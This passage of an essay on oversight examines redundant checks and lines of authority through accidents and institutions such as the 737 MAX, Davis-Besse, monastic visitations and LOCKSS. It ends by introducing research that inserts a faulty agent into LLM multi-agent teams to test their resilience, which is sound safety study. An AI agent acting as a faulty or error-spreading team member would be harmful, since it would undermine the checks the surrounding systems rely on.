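The best argument for hierarchy starts from accidents in which no component fails. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The lander's legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The software registered this as a landing and shut down the engines, as its specification required, and the lander crashed. Spare legs or a second copy of the software would not have helped, because each part worked as designed.

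Leveson and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. A valve can be reliable, but nobody can say whether it is safe without knowing what it is connected to. Somebody therefore has to set constraints on how the parts interact, such as a rule that the power must be off whenever an access door is open. Usually only a level above the parts has enough information to do this. It sends the constraints down, and the level below reports whether they are holding. Accidents happen when a constraint is missing or unenforced, or when the reports give the people above a false picture, as with the manager who thought that shuttle foam was only a maintenance problem.

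Leveson and colleagues treat overlapping control as a hazard in itself. Two people in charge of the same process may each assume that the other has acted, or may give conflicting instructions. They also rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe. Removing a hazard usually works better and costs less.

They are also sceptical about letting people on the spot decide for themselves. The junior sailor who may stop a landing on an aircraft carrier can only move things towards a state that is nearly always safe. But at a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may climb into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot cannot see the whole airport, so the people who design its procedures have to fix the problem.

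This is a strong argument about who should set the rules, but a weaker defence of a single reporting line. NASA already had levels, constraints and reports in 1986. The same manager could impose a launch constraint and waive it, and those above him learned only what people at his level chose to report. Leveson and colleagues would fairly call this inadequate control, a term they use to cover shared values and procedures as well as orders, not to mean military command. Almost any accident can count as inadequate control once it has happened, so accidents alone cannot test the theory. It is more useful for examining a structure in advance and asking how people at each level would find out that they were wrong.

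### What SUBSAFE combines

SUBSAFE supports both sides of the argument. Its requirements come down a single line, from one manual, with one named expert for each technical field and one official who certifies the submarine. These constraints are about as clear as Leveson and colleagues could ask for. Evidence goes up separately through the programme manager, the technical experts and the auditors, none of whom can silence the others. These reporting routes form a lattice, with serial approval as its decision rule.

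The lattice is inside the hierarchy, and its checks are only partly separate. The safety office and the technical experts for submarine systems belong to the same directorate, whose head certifies submarines after a major overhaul. A different directorate, Sullivan's, has the final say on technical requirements. NASA's safety staff also worked inside the organisation they reviewed. One difference is that the Navy's safety office has an explicit right to stop certification, so a superior who wants to proceed must settle its objection first.

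Other organisations may find the arrangement hard to copy. Leveson and colleagues note that SUBSAFE has one narrow goal that seldom conflicts with the Navy's others, since a flooded submarine cannot carry out missions. The Navy has no competitors to put it out of business, and the public rarely hears when it misses a target, whereas NASA's delays are public and Congress decides its budget each year. A veto is also easiest to respect when stopping is safe. A submarine without a certificate stays in port, and Challenger could have stayed on its launch pad, but a veto could not make Columbia safe once it was in orbit with a damaged wing.

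## Aircraft certification and nuclear inspection

An aviation regulator can veto a new aircraft before it carries any passengers, while stopping is still safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had that power over the Boeing 737 MAX and approved it in March 2017. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

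Both crashes involved flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It switched on when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

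### What Boeing's employees approved

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people in industry. Most aviation authorities also delegate such work, because it gives them access to experts they could not employ themselves. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45, including 24 engineers, and also did the certification work that the agency had not delegated. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes.

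*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA convened after the second MAX crash. Its members came from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the FAA, though none of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. The panel found that the FAA at first let Boeing's certification unit accept about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans, and delegated more as the work went on. The FAA initially kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated that too.

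According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an employee in Boeing's unit with authority to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company in 2016 that MCAS might activate repeatedly and that a faulty sensor might give it false data. He did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the redesigned aircraft, the first two safety issues on its list were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands.

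Boeing's procedures discouraged members of its certification unit from going to the FAA. They had to try to settle any difficulty inside the company first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand one of the agency's documented methods, and then had to give their unit a summary of the conversation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on these employees. The FAA's oversight office had already found such pressure in interviews with them and required corrective action.

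Not all of them objected to the company's plans. An internal email from 2013 shows one agreeing that Boeing should describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the House report, which uses harsh language ("culture of concealment"). But the international panel, which had no part in American party politics, also concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS.

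### What the FAA saw

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the information was scattered across many documents, and different parts of it reached groups that did not work together. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing, which made it much more aggressive. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not describe the extension. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

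The rules also limited what the FAA examined. Legally, the MAX was a modified version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so the review covered only the changes and the areas they affected. Boeing had not changed the sensors, and MCAS did not affect them. MCAS depended on the sensors, but the rules did not require anyone to examine an unchanged part, even if a new one relied on it. The panel recommended closing this gap.

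Boeing and the FAA also shared a weak assumption about pilots. FAA guidance told test pilots to allow about one second to recognise a fault and three to react, and Boeing designed MCAS assuming that an airline pilot would respond within the same four seconds. In that time, MCAS would move the stabiliser just over one degree, at 0.27 degrees per second. The panel found no study supporting the guidance, and the three-second figure went back decades. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA and was not required to.

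Boeing's safety assessment also used a questionable factor of one in a thousand. A hazardous MCAS failure had to have a probability below one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by this factor to allow for how rarely the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system itself could fail with a probability of nearly one in 10,000 and still meet the requirement. The panel thought the factor was meant for choosing flight tests and should not have been used in this calculation.

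A separate FAA group, the Flight Standardization Board, decided how much training pilots needed to move to the MAX. In early 2016 Boeing dropped MCAS from the draft of the pilots' operating manual. The board therefore lacked the information it needed to judge the training and had no way of knowing that anything was missing.

The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have made MCAS safer. If the agency's engineers had understood that MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, they would probably have asked for a formal analysis. That analysis would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The panel was judging with hindsight, and better information may not have been enough. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes cases in which the FAA's technical experts considered other Boeing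 designs potentially unsafe, but their managers sided with the company. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns.

### How far other countries relied on the FAA

Aviation authorities usually leave the most detailed examination to the country where the manufacturer designs the aircraft. Other authorities then validate the result, concentrating on selected points. The European and Canadian authorities had both reviewed how Boeing managed the development of the MAX, so three regulators had some part in approving it. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA engineers would not have learned the key details of MCAS from Boeing's certification documents. European or Canadian engineers who depended on the same documents would have been no more likely to learn them.

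Suppose the pump company's documents leave out 15 per cent of hazards, and an authority that relies on them misses 20 per cent of the hazards they describe. That authority misses 32 per cent of all hazards. Three such authorities, each with a veto, miss about 16 per cent, and adding more can never bring the figure below 15 per cent. If one such authority instead works alongside another that tests the pump itself and independently misses 20 per cent of all hazards, together they miss only 6.4 per cent.

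After the first crash, other countries still depended largely on the FAA. International rules restrict what participants in an accident investigation can reveal, so authorities outside the investigation had to trust the country of design to act in their interest. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for dealing with unwanted stabiliser movement, and the second crash came four months later.

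This time, China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019. They had not yet established what was wrong with the aircraft, but each could close its own airspace without the FAA's consent.

### What the separate reviews added

The international panel found problems well beyond the single sensor. It could not determine how the autopilot complied with one of the rules Boeing had said it met. It noticed that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force a pilot needs to turn the manual trim wheel, which moves the stabiliser. It also said that MCAS and related functions might have legally counted as a stall-identification system, which a single failure should not activate by mistake. The panel had only about five months, and investigation and export rules limited what it could see.

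The FAA also appointed an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesign, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency refused to rely on the FAA's approval of the changes. It reviewed the design and flew the aircraft itself, and allowed the MAX to return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Europe and Canada added a procedure, not required by the FAA, for silencing a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and restricted the use of the autopilot on certain precision approaches.

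These additions show that a second authority with its own test results can reach different conclusions from the first. They do not establish that the European regulator would have caught the MCAS fault in 2017, because by 2019 regulators already knew to examine that system.

### Delegation since the crashes

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and these employees may speak to FAA engineers directly. For critical systems, the agency cannot delegate its review of the safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. These changes address two failures in the MCAS case, the blocked conversations and the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

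The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing the certificate that each finished MAX needs before delivery, and later did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue these certificates again in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the other weeks. It had renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years from June 2025, so the company's employees still approve much of its work in 2026. The alternating weeks resemble the rotation of state and federal bank examiners, and similarly let the FAA compare Boeing's findings with its own.

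### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* puts its area at 20 to 30 square inches (130 to 190 square centimetres). Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes through which control rods enter the vessel, and had eaten through more than six inches (17 centimetres) of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure water, which it was not designed to do.

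Several bodies had evidence of the leak or knew that such leaks could happen.

| Body | Evidence it had | Why it did not stop the plant |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy, the owner | Rust and boric acid on the lid, and air filters clogged with rust particles | Blamed the deposits on a familiar, less serious leak |
| Inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the plant | A photograph of the rust and acid in 2000, and other signs of a leak | Did not recognise their importance or fully pass them on |
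| NRC headquarters | Reports of cracked nozzles at other plants | Accepted a later inspection date, partly on the owner's assurances |
| The wider nuclear industry | Experience of cracks and acid leaks in the United States and France | Believed that operators would notice a leak before it did serious damage |

*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* explains that in 1993 the industry thought severe corrosion unlikely because somebody would detect the leak first, and that the NRC agreed. That argument depends on somebody looking at a clean lid. At Davis-Besse, old deposits covered part of the lid and made a new leak hard to recognise. The NRC had adopted the industry's conclusion without making sure that each plant met this condition.

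GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the NRC should have discovered the corrosion but did not have accurate information about the plant. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. Relying on an owner's reputation is defensible because inspectors have limited time and should spend more of it on bad plants, but the reputation then depends partly on nobody having looked for problems.

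The NRC had a last chance in 2001, when dangerous nozzle cracks at other plants led it to seek inspections of the most vulnerable reactors by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until a scheduled shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency accepted a mid-February shutdown instead. GAO found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later acknowledged that employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million.

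The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft did not give a balanced picture of its actions, but the agency's own task force had also criticized it. Howell (2002), in *Degradation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Reactor Pressure Vessel Head*, reported that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to follow up relevant experience from other reactors. The task force also found that the NRC had not put together information it already had. According to working notes from one of the task force's meetings (NRC, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting*, 2002), the NRC's reactor office had not reviewed the French experience. The task force made 51 recommendations, and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that senior managers endorsed all but two.

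The NRC had the power to act. Eight days after the discovery, it sent FirstEnergy a letter requiring the agency's approval before Davis-Besse could restart, as the NRC (2002) later confirmed. The plant stayed shut for two years.

### Institutional strength in depth

Nuclear engineers protect a reactor with defence in depth, a series of barriers and safety systems designed so that one can fail without causing a disaster. The International Nuclear Safety Group's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017), known as INSAG-27, applies the same idea to institutions. The group advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. It calls the result "institutional strength in depth", and its main layers are:

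- **The operator**, which bears the main responsibility for safety. Its internal safety reviewers need some independence from the managers who run the plant for profit.
- **Industry peers**, who visit one another's plants. They work for other companies, and they have a reason to be strict because an accident anywhere damages the whole industry.
- **The regulator**, which needs legal separation from anyone who promotes nuclear power, as well as its own experts and enough money. Foreign regulators review its work in turn.
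- **The public**, including workers, neighbours, the press and parliament. These people can put pressure on the other layers, but only if operators and regulators publish what they know.

INSAG-27 draws on the Fukushima accident of 2011. Japan's nuclear regulator at the time belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so it was not an independent layer of oversight. According to the IAEA, the main message of INSAG-27 is that strong institutions should interact and reinforce one another.

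Interaction between the layers can also weaken them. When the NRC agreed with the industry in 1993, each became more confident, but the plants did not become safer. A regulator adds a check when it questions the industry's reasoning rather than adopting its conclusion. Peer reviews are usually confidential, which encourages plant staff to be candid but leaves the public unable to act on the findings. INSAG-27 offers a philosophy for designing institutions but does not measure whether countries with more of these layers have fewer accidents.

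### Evidence and the power to stop

Whether each overseer gathers its own evidence and can stop the work itself is a better test of such a system than the number of overseers. Davis-Besse had most of these layers on paper, and the MAX had several regulators, but in both cases the people with direct evidence were mostly not the ones who could stop the work. The Boeing employee who worried about the faulty sensor knew the design directly, but he worked for the company he would have had to delay. The NRC inspectors saw the rust, but their superiors had to decide whether to close the plant. The FAA and NRC headquarters could stop the work but depended heavily on what the companies told them. The US Navy's submarine safety office, by contrast, both audits the work and has the right to stop certification.

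An overseer can pass this test and still fail, as the NRC did when its inspectors had a photograph of the problem but did not understand it. An authority can also sometimes act well on little evidence of its own, as in the groundings of March 2019. Two similar crashes of a new aircraft were reason enough to stop flying it, and keeping it on the ground was safe.

If every national authority repeated the work of Boeing's 1,500 people, new aircraft would cost far more and arrive much later. An authority could instead test a few critical systems itself, choosing them without the manufacturer's say. Duflo and colleagues' engineers in Gujarat similarly repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. Random selection alone might have missed MCAS, so authorities would also need to pick out new functions and the old parts those functions depend on.

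### Overlaps that worked

Accident reports are a biased sample of how overlapping checks perform, because they cover only cases in which every check failed. Suppose 50 pump designs are hazardous and two independent reviewers each miss 20 per cent. The first misses ten, the second catches eight of those, and two reach patients. An investigator who studies only those two designs will find that the second reviewer failed both times, although she caught eight of the ten hazardous designs that reached her.

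Davis-Besse was a partial success because evidence from other reactors helped expose a hazard there. After other plants found cracked nozzles, the NRC insisted on inspections, although it agreed to a delay at Davis-Besse. The inspection there found cracks too, and workers repairing them came across the cavity by chance.

Aviation has a broader record of success. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one airline passenger death in the United States in more than ten years. Regulators delegated work to manufacturers and relied on one another throughout that period. The panel also described an FAA process for finding dangers in reports from factories, engineers and aircraft in service. Most of the problems it handles are discovered before anyone dies, and the panel judged that the resulting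 repairs generally prevent fatal accidents.

These figures make it hard to argue that delegation or reliance on foreign regulators is always reckless. But they don't isolate the effect of overlapping review, because better engines, training and air traffic control also reduce accidents. To measure that effect, regulators would have to record which authority first noticed each serious design fault before certification, and whether the others had already approved the design.

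## Institutions that last for centuries and checks that decay

If regulators recorded which authority caught each design fault, they would also learn which authorities had stopped catching any. Without such records, a reviewer's lapse can stay latent until a hazard gets through. How long the lapse lasts depends on how often somebody tests the check.

### How often to test a check

Suppose each reviewer at the pump company lapses at a constant rate, λ, of 5 per cent a year, and that a lapsed reviewer approves everything. The company tests its reviewers by giving each of them a design with a known fault, and it corrects any lapse at once. The chance that a reviewer is still working properly *t* years after a test is exp(−λ*t*), or 95 per cent after one year and 61 per cent after ten. Averaged over the whole interval *T* between two tests, this chance is (1 − exp(−λ*T*)) ÷ λ*T*. The rest of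 the time, the check is dead:

share of time dead = 1 − (1 − exp(−λ*T*)) ÷ λ*T*

A check tested every ten years is not working 21 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for one tested every year. For short intervals, the formula gives a value close to λ*T* ÷ 2, because a reviewer who lapses does so, on average, about halfway between two tests.

| Test interval | One check dead | Both of two checks dead |
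|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 years | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| 10 years | 21% | 5.8% |
| 20 years | 37% | 17% |
| Never (chance in year 50) | 92% | 84% |

The last column assumes that the two reviewers lapse independently and that the company tests both on the same day. A single reviewer tested yearly is lapsed less often than both members of a pair tested every ten years. The company can reduce the time that both are lapsed from 5.8 per cent to 3.9 per cent by testing them alternately, five years apart, without adding any tests.

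Redundant checks that nobody tests decay while still appearing to work. Two working reviewers, each with a veto, together miss 4 per cent of hazards. After twenty years without a test, each has a 63 per cent chance of having lapsed, and the pair can be expected to miss about half of all hazards, even though every release form still carries two signatures. Where hazards are rare, only a test will reveal that a reviewer has lapsed.

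A test can also miss some of the ways a check fails. A planted fault shows whether a reviewer reads the logs, but not whether she would stop a release that her director badly wants. If a check has a 5 per cent chance of lapsing each year and a yearly test reveals only four fifths of lapses, the chance of an undetected lapse is 1 per cent a year. After twenty years, there is an 18 per cent chance that the check no longer works and no test has revealed it.

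Each test also takes a reviewer away from her work for a period τ, so the total share of time lost is roughly λ*T* ÷ 2 + τ ÷ *T*, which is smallest when *T* = √(2τ ÷ λ). For a test that takes a week, the best interval is about ten and a half months. Testing more often would take up more reviewing time than it saved.

### Who inspects the head of the order

Somebody must also test the person at the top. The Cistercians, an order of Catholic monks, provided for this in their twelfth-century constitution, the Charter of Charity (*Charta Caritatis*). Their first abbey was Cîteaux in Burgundy, founded in 1098. When an abbey had enough monks, it sent some of them to start a daughter house, which could later have daughters of its own. The charter required the abbot of each mother house to inspect all its daughters every year, in person or through another abbot.

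That rule alone would have left Cîteaux without an inspector, so the charter had its first four daughter houses inspect it in turn. The abbots of La Ferté, Pontigny, Clairvaux and Morimond had to visit once a year, and only illness excused them from going in person.

The charter also limited what an inspector could gain. Cîteaux renounced any payment from the other houses, so a visitor who found fault lost no fee, unlike the auditors whom factories in Gujarat chose and paid. The abbot of Cîteaux could not dispose of anything belonging to an abbey he visited without the consent of its abbot and monks, and he was to correct breaches of the rule in the local abbot's presence and with his advice.

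An abbot who broke the rule received up to four warnings from the head of his mother house. If he neither reformed nor resigned, a small assembly of abbots removed him. The abbots of the four daughter houses gave these warnings to the abbot of Cîteaux, but they could not depose him by themselves. They had to bring the case to the General Chapter, the yearly meeting of all the abbots, or call a special assembly if waiting would take too long. If the monks of Cîteaux sided with their abbot, the Chapter would meet elsewhere, at a place the four chose, so that a rebellious abbot could not obstruct the meeting by hosting it.

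The General Chapter provided a second route for reporting problems. The Chapter discussed disciplinary problems and issued new legislation, according to the University of Sheffield. An abbot whose mother house was lax could still face criticism there from the rest of the order. But only abbots could make accusations at the Chapter, so a monk with a complaint about his abbot needed the visitor or another abbot to take it up.

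In a closed chain of inspection, each side has a reason to be lenient in return for leniency. The abbot of Cîteaux, for example, inspected the same four abbots who inspected him. The order also needed an outsider when the inspectors and its head disagreed about their powers. In the 1260s the abbots of Cîteaux and Clairvaux fell out over the rights of the first daughters, and Pope Clement IV settled the dispute in 1265.

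### How long Benedictine abbeys lasted

The Cistercians grew out of a reform of the older Benedictine tradition, whose abbeys are more independent of one another. In *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008) asked how well these abbeys had coped with leaders who enriched themselves or neglected their duties. They collected data on all 133 men's abbeys that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland.

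The average abbey lasted 604 years. The researchers then excluded the years before 1000, when the order had not yet taken its later form, and counted an abbey as two foundations if it closed completely and later reopened. This gave 150 foundations with an average lifetime of 463 years.

| Outcome | Foundations | Average lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|
| Still open | 25 | 287 so far |
| Closed by outside forces | 79 | 568 |
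| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 540 |
| Closed through mismanagement | 20 | 387 |
| Became a collegiate church, where members could own property | 11 | 313 |
| Closed through control failures, such as a hostile takeover | 9 | 325 |

Rost and colleagues attribute the last three outcomes, which account for 40 foundations, to failures of governance. That is about one failure for every 1,700 years of an abbey's existence. They call this share, a quarter of the foundations, a maximum, but they concede that an abbey's excessive wealth or poor reputation may have helped provoke outsiders to close it, in which case the true share is higher.

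The shorter lives of the badly governed abbeys are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the abbeys that outside forces closed were shut in two waves, during the Reformation and in the state seizures of church property around 1803, so an abbey had to survive until one of those dates to be counted in that group. The researchers also note that no abbey has failed through bad governance since 1862, which they see as consistent with improved oversight. But the 25 abbeys still open have existed for a combined total of only about 2,800 years since then. At the long-run rate, one or two would be expected to fail in that time, and there is about a one in five chance that none would.

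Rost and colleagues attribute most of this stability to checks inside each abbey. A candidate lives with the monks for several months, then spends a year as a novice and three more under temporary vows before the community votes on him. Full members elect their abbot and decide important business matters. Because they expect to stay for life, they have good reason to speak up when things go wrong.

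These checks fail when the abbot and the monks enrich themselves together, or when none of them cares about the abbey's finances. Outside visitors are meant for such cases. Every four or five years, delegates from the regional association of abbeys examine the accounts, interview the monks, and ask about discipline and the abuse of authority. Representatives of the abbeys elect the head of this association, so here too the inspected help choose the chief inspector. If an abbey's internal discipline lapsed at the pump company's rate of 5 per cent a year, the abbey would be without working discipline 9 to 12 per cent of the time under these visits, and 2.5 per cent of the time under the Cistercians' yearly visits. The study did not compare abbeys with and without visitors, so it cannot show how much the visits contributed.

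### The emperor's censors

The Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, had a large corps of inspectors, but nobody could inspect the emperor. Charles Hucker's *The Censorial System of Ming China* (1966) describes how the inspectors worked. About a hundred investigating censors, most of them fairly junior, could accuse even the most senior officials of misconduct. They wrote directly to the emperor, without their own chiefs' approval. Some spent a year touring a province, where they checked records, inspected prisons and heard complaints.

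A separate body of supervising secretaries monitored the paperwork of the six ministries and could return even an imperial order for reconsideration. Censors and secretaries could also accuse one another. No minister could stop all of these officials from writing, so they formed a lattice for making accusations, but the emperor alone decided every accusation.

Hucker compared the calm decade from 1424 to 1434, when the censors disciplined the bureaucracy fairly effectively, with the years from 1620 to 1627. In the 1620s the young Tianqi emperor took little interest in government and left much of it to a palace eunuch, Wei Zhongxian. In 1624 a senior censor, Yang Lian, accused Wei of 24 crimes, but the emperor rejected the charges. A year later Yang had died after being tortured in prison, and Wei's supporters in the censorate were using accusations to destroy Wei's remaining opponents.

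The warning reached the emperor, so more routes to him would not have helped. The Ming censors could only appeal to him, even though he was the one neglecting his duties, and they had no procedure like the Cistercians' for dealing with a negligent head. The censors' freedom to accuse did harm even before Wei's rise, because rival factions used it against each other and could drive out capable officials.

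### What survival can and cannot show

Chinese governments kept censors in some form for about two thousand years, though several dynasties fell in that time. Such long survival does not prove that an institution works, because surviving institutions are a selected sample. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 monasteries have outside visitors, that visits make no difference to survival, and that a tenth of the monasteries last for 500 years. Ninety of the 100 survivors will then have visitors, and a researcher who studied only the survivors could easily credit the visits for their survival.

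Rost and colleagues avoided the simplest version of this mistake by counting the closed abbeys. But they chose the Benedictines partly because the order had more than a thousand years' experience, and an order that died out early would not have attracted the same study. Benedictine abbeys also share one basic rule and similar internal checks. To learn what those checks achieve, researchers would need to include orders that organised themselves differently and vanished.

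Plain hierarchies can also last for centuries. The Benedictines and the Cistercians both answer to the pope, whose office is older than either order, and church law lets nobody on earth judge him. Longevity alone is therefore at least as good an argument for an unchecked head as for mutual inspection.

An institution's survival also does not show that the people in its care are safe. In 2010 many reports of child abuse in Catholic institutions became public in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues (2015), in *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures*, surveyed 106 men's religious communities in these countries about their visits from inspectors. Fourteen had abuse cases with substantial numbers of victims and perpetrators. The Benedictines and the Jesuits were the worst affected orders in the region. Inspectors visited Benedictine houses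 every 5.3 years on average and Jesuit houses every 1.2 years, the longest and shortest intervals among the six orders for which the study gives figures.

Across all the communities, more frequent visits were associated with slightly fewer abuse cases, but the link disappeared when the researchers also counted about 20 serious breaches of other rules. The visitors' focus seemed to matter more than how often they came. Communities whose visitors gave relatively more weight to conduct and communal life than to finances had less misconduct of both kinds. The researchers call these results preliminary. Much of the abuse revealed in 2010 had happened decades earlier, so the survey mostly described visits made after the abuse. The survey also stayed open until July 2010, when some leaders already knew of the scandals.

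The procedure leaves room for concealment. Visitors announce themselves in advance, sometimes with a questionnaire. Inauen and colleagues note that this gives members time to prepare and perhaps to hide things. Franciscan visitors are not allowed to reveal the names of friars they have learned something harmful about. Secrecy encourages monks to speak freely, but it also keeps the evidence inside the order.

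The meaning of a visitor's good report depends on what he was looking for, since an abbey can be solvent, well run and centuries old while its pupils are in danger. Before the scandals, the chief visitor of the Swiss Benedictines told Rost and colleagues that he could not remember any trouble with mismanagement, control failures or enrichment in eight years. He may well have been right, but he was talking about management, and in a country where Inauen and colleagues later found disproportionately few abuse cases.

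### Libraries that repair one another's copies

Engineers who want something to last can design their own tests instead of relying on survivors. Research libraries have to preserve electronic journals, but a damaged file can sit on a disk for years before anyone opens it. In the LOCKSS system ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), each library collects its own copy of a journal from the publisher's website, and the libraries' computers check their copies against one another.

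*Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* explains the procedure, which each computer typically repeats every three months:

1. The computer picks a random sample of the other libraries that hold the same material and sends them a fresh random number.
2. Each of the others combines this number with its copy to calculate a short code. Because the number is new, an old answer from before the copy was damaged won't work.
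3. The first computer compares these codes with its own copy, block by block.
4. If the vote goes heavily against its copy, for example if 80 per cent of the others disagree, it treats the copy as damaged. It obtains a replacement from one of them and can check the replacement against the votes.

Regular tests of this kind can be more useful than a large number of copies. Suppose seven libraries each hold a copy, and each copy suffers hidden damage at a rate of 5 per cent a year, independently of the others. If nobody checks, there is a 55 per cent chance that all seven will be damaged after fifty years. If the libraries check and repair their copies every three months, the chance that a majority (four or more) will be damaged within the same three months at any time in those fifty years is about one in 6,000.

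This is also why the system can use cheap machines. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* treats low cost as essential, since a library that cannot afford to take part for decades adds nothing to the archive. The paper also describes a rule that discourages free-riding by letting a library obtain a repair only if it has taken part in earlier polls and shown that it once held the material.

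No library serves as the master archive, so there is no top level to inspect. Each computer determines only whether its own copy is sound, which is easier than Byzantine agreement. *2 P2P or Not 2 P2P?* explains that the computers rely on the consensus and never on any single other library, because otherwise a damaged copy could spread and replace every good one. According to *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems*, an attacker who wants to alter an article must change the great majority of copies within a short period, or the remaining good copies will be used to repair the altered ones.

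The polls would still confirm a faulty file if the publisher had supplied it to every library, and a flaw in the software that all the libraries run could damage many copies at once. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* recommends combining the polls with a different check, in which a library compares a file with a code calculated from it earlier. Together, the two methods would resist loss and damage better than either alone.

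### Remembering where the waste is

Nuclear waste remains dangerous for much longer than any library or monastery has existed. Several countries plan to bury it in deep repositories, which they will operate for decades and then seal. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Radioactive Waste Management and Constructing Memory for Future Generations* (2015) states that a sealed repository must stay safe for millennia without anyone present to look after it. The rock and the engineered barriers must contain the waste, because no society can guarantee that its inspectors will still be there.

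The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, wants people to remember nuclear waste sites so that later generations can make informed decisions about them. People who have forgotten the waste might, for example, drill into it. The agency's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory Across Generations* (2019) lists 35 ways to preserve this knowledge and gives guidance on combining them. Some methods, such as a stone marker at the site, carry a message directly to readers in the distant future. Others depend on each generation to pass the message on, as when an archive's staff copy old records into a format that people can still read.

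These methods fail in different ways. A marker needs no staff, but it can become unreadable, and nobody today can test whether people will understand it in 5,000 years. An archive's staff can translate and update its records, but only while the archive has funding.

Over such periods, a variety of methods is not enough unless somebody also restores those that are lost. Suppose a country uses five methods to preserve a memory, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per year of being lost, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 90 per cent after 1,000 years, but about one in 4,400 after 10,000 years. If somebody checks all five every century and uses the survivors to restore the others, the chance that the memory lasts 10,000 years rises to 99.9 per cent.

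That figure assumes that the losses stay independent and that somebody keeps making the checks for 10,000 years. A war or the disappearance of a language could remove several methods at once, which is a reason to keep some records abroad and in more than one language. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2025) describes how the agency is continuing its work through an expert group on awareness preservation, which is looking for new approaches. If a later generation lets such groups lapse, the archives and markers may remain for centuries with nobody checking that people can still understand them, so the repository itself must be safe without them.

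## Experiments on how AI agents are arranged

It takes centuries to learn whether a monastery's checks work, but researchers can run a team of AI agents thousands of times, with and without a fault, then rearrange the team and run it again. Three large studies have done this, and their results seem to conflict. Hierarchical teams withstood errors best in one study and failed almost every time in another.

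### One faulty agent in six teams

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now obsolete, so the comparison between systems matters more than the scores. They sorted the systems into three kinds:

- In linear systems, each agent passes its work to the next. Self-collaboration, for example, has an analyst, a coder and a tester.
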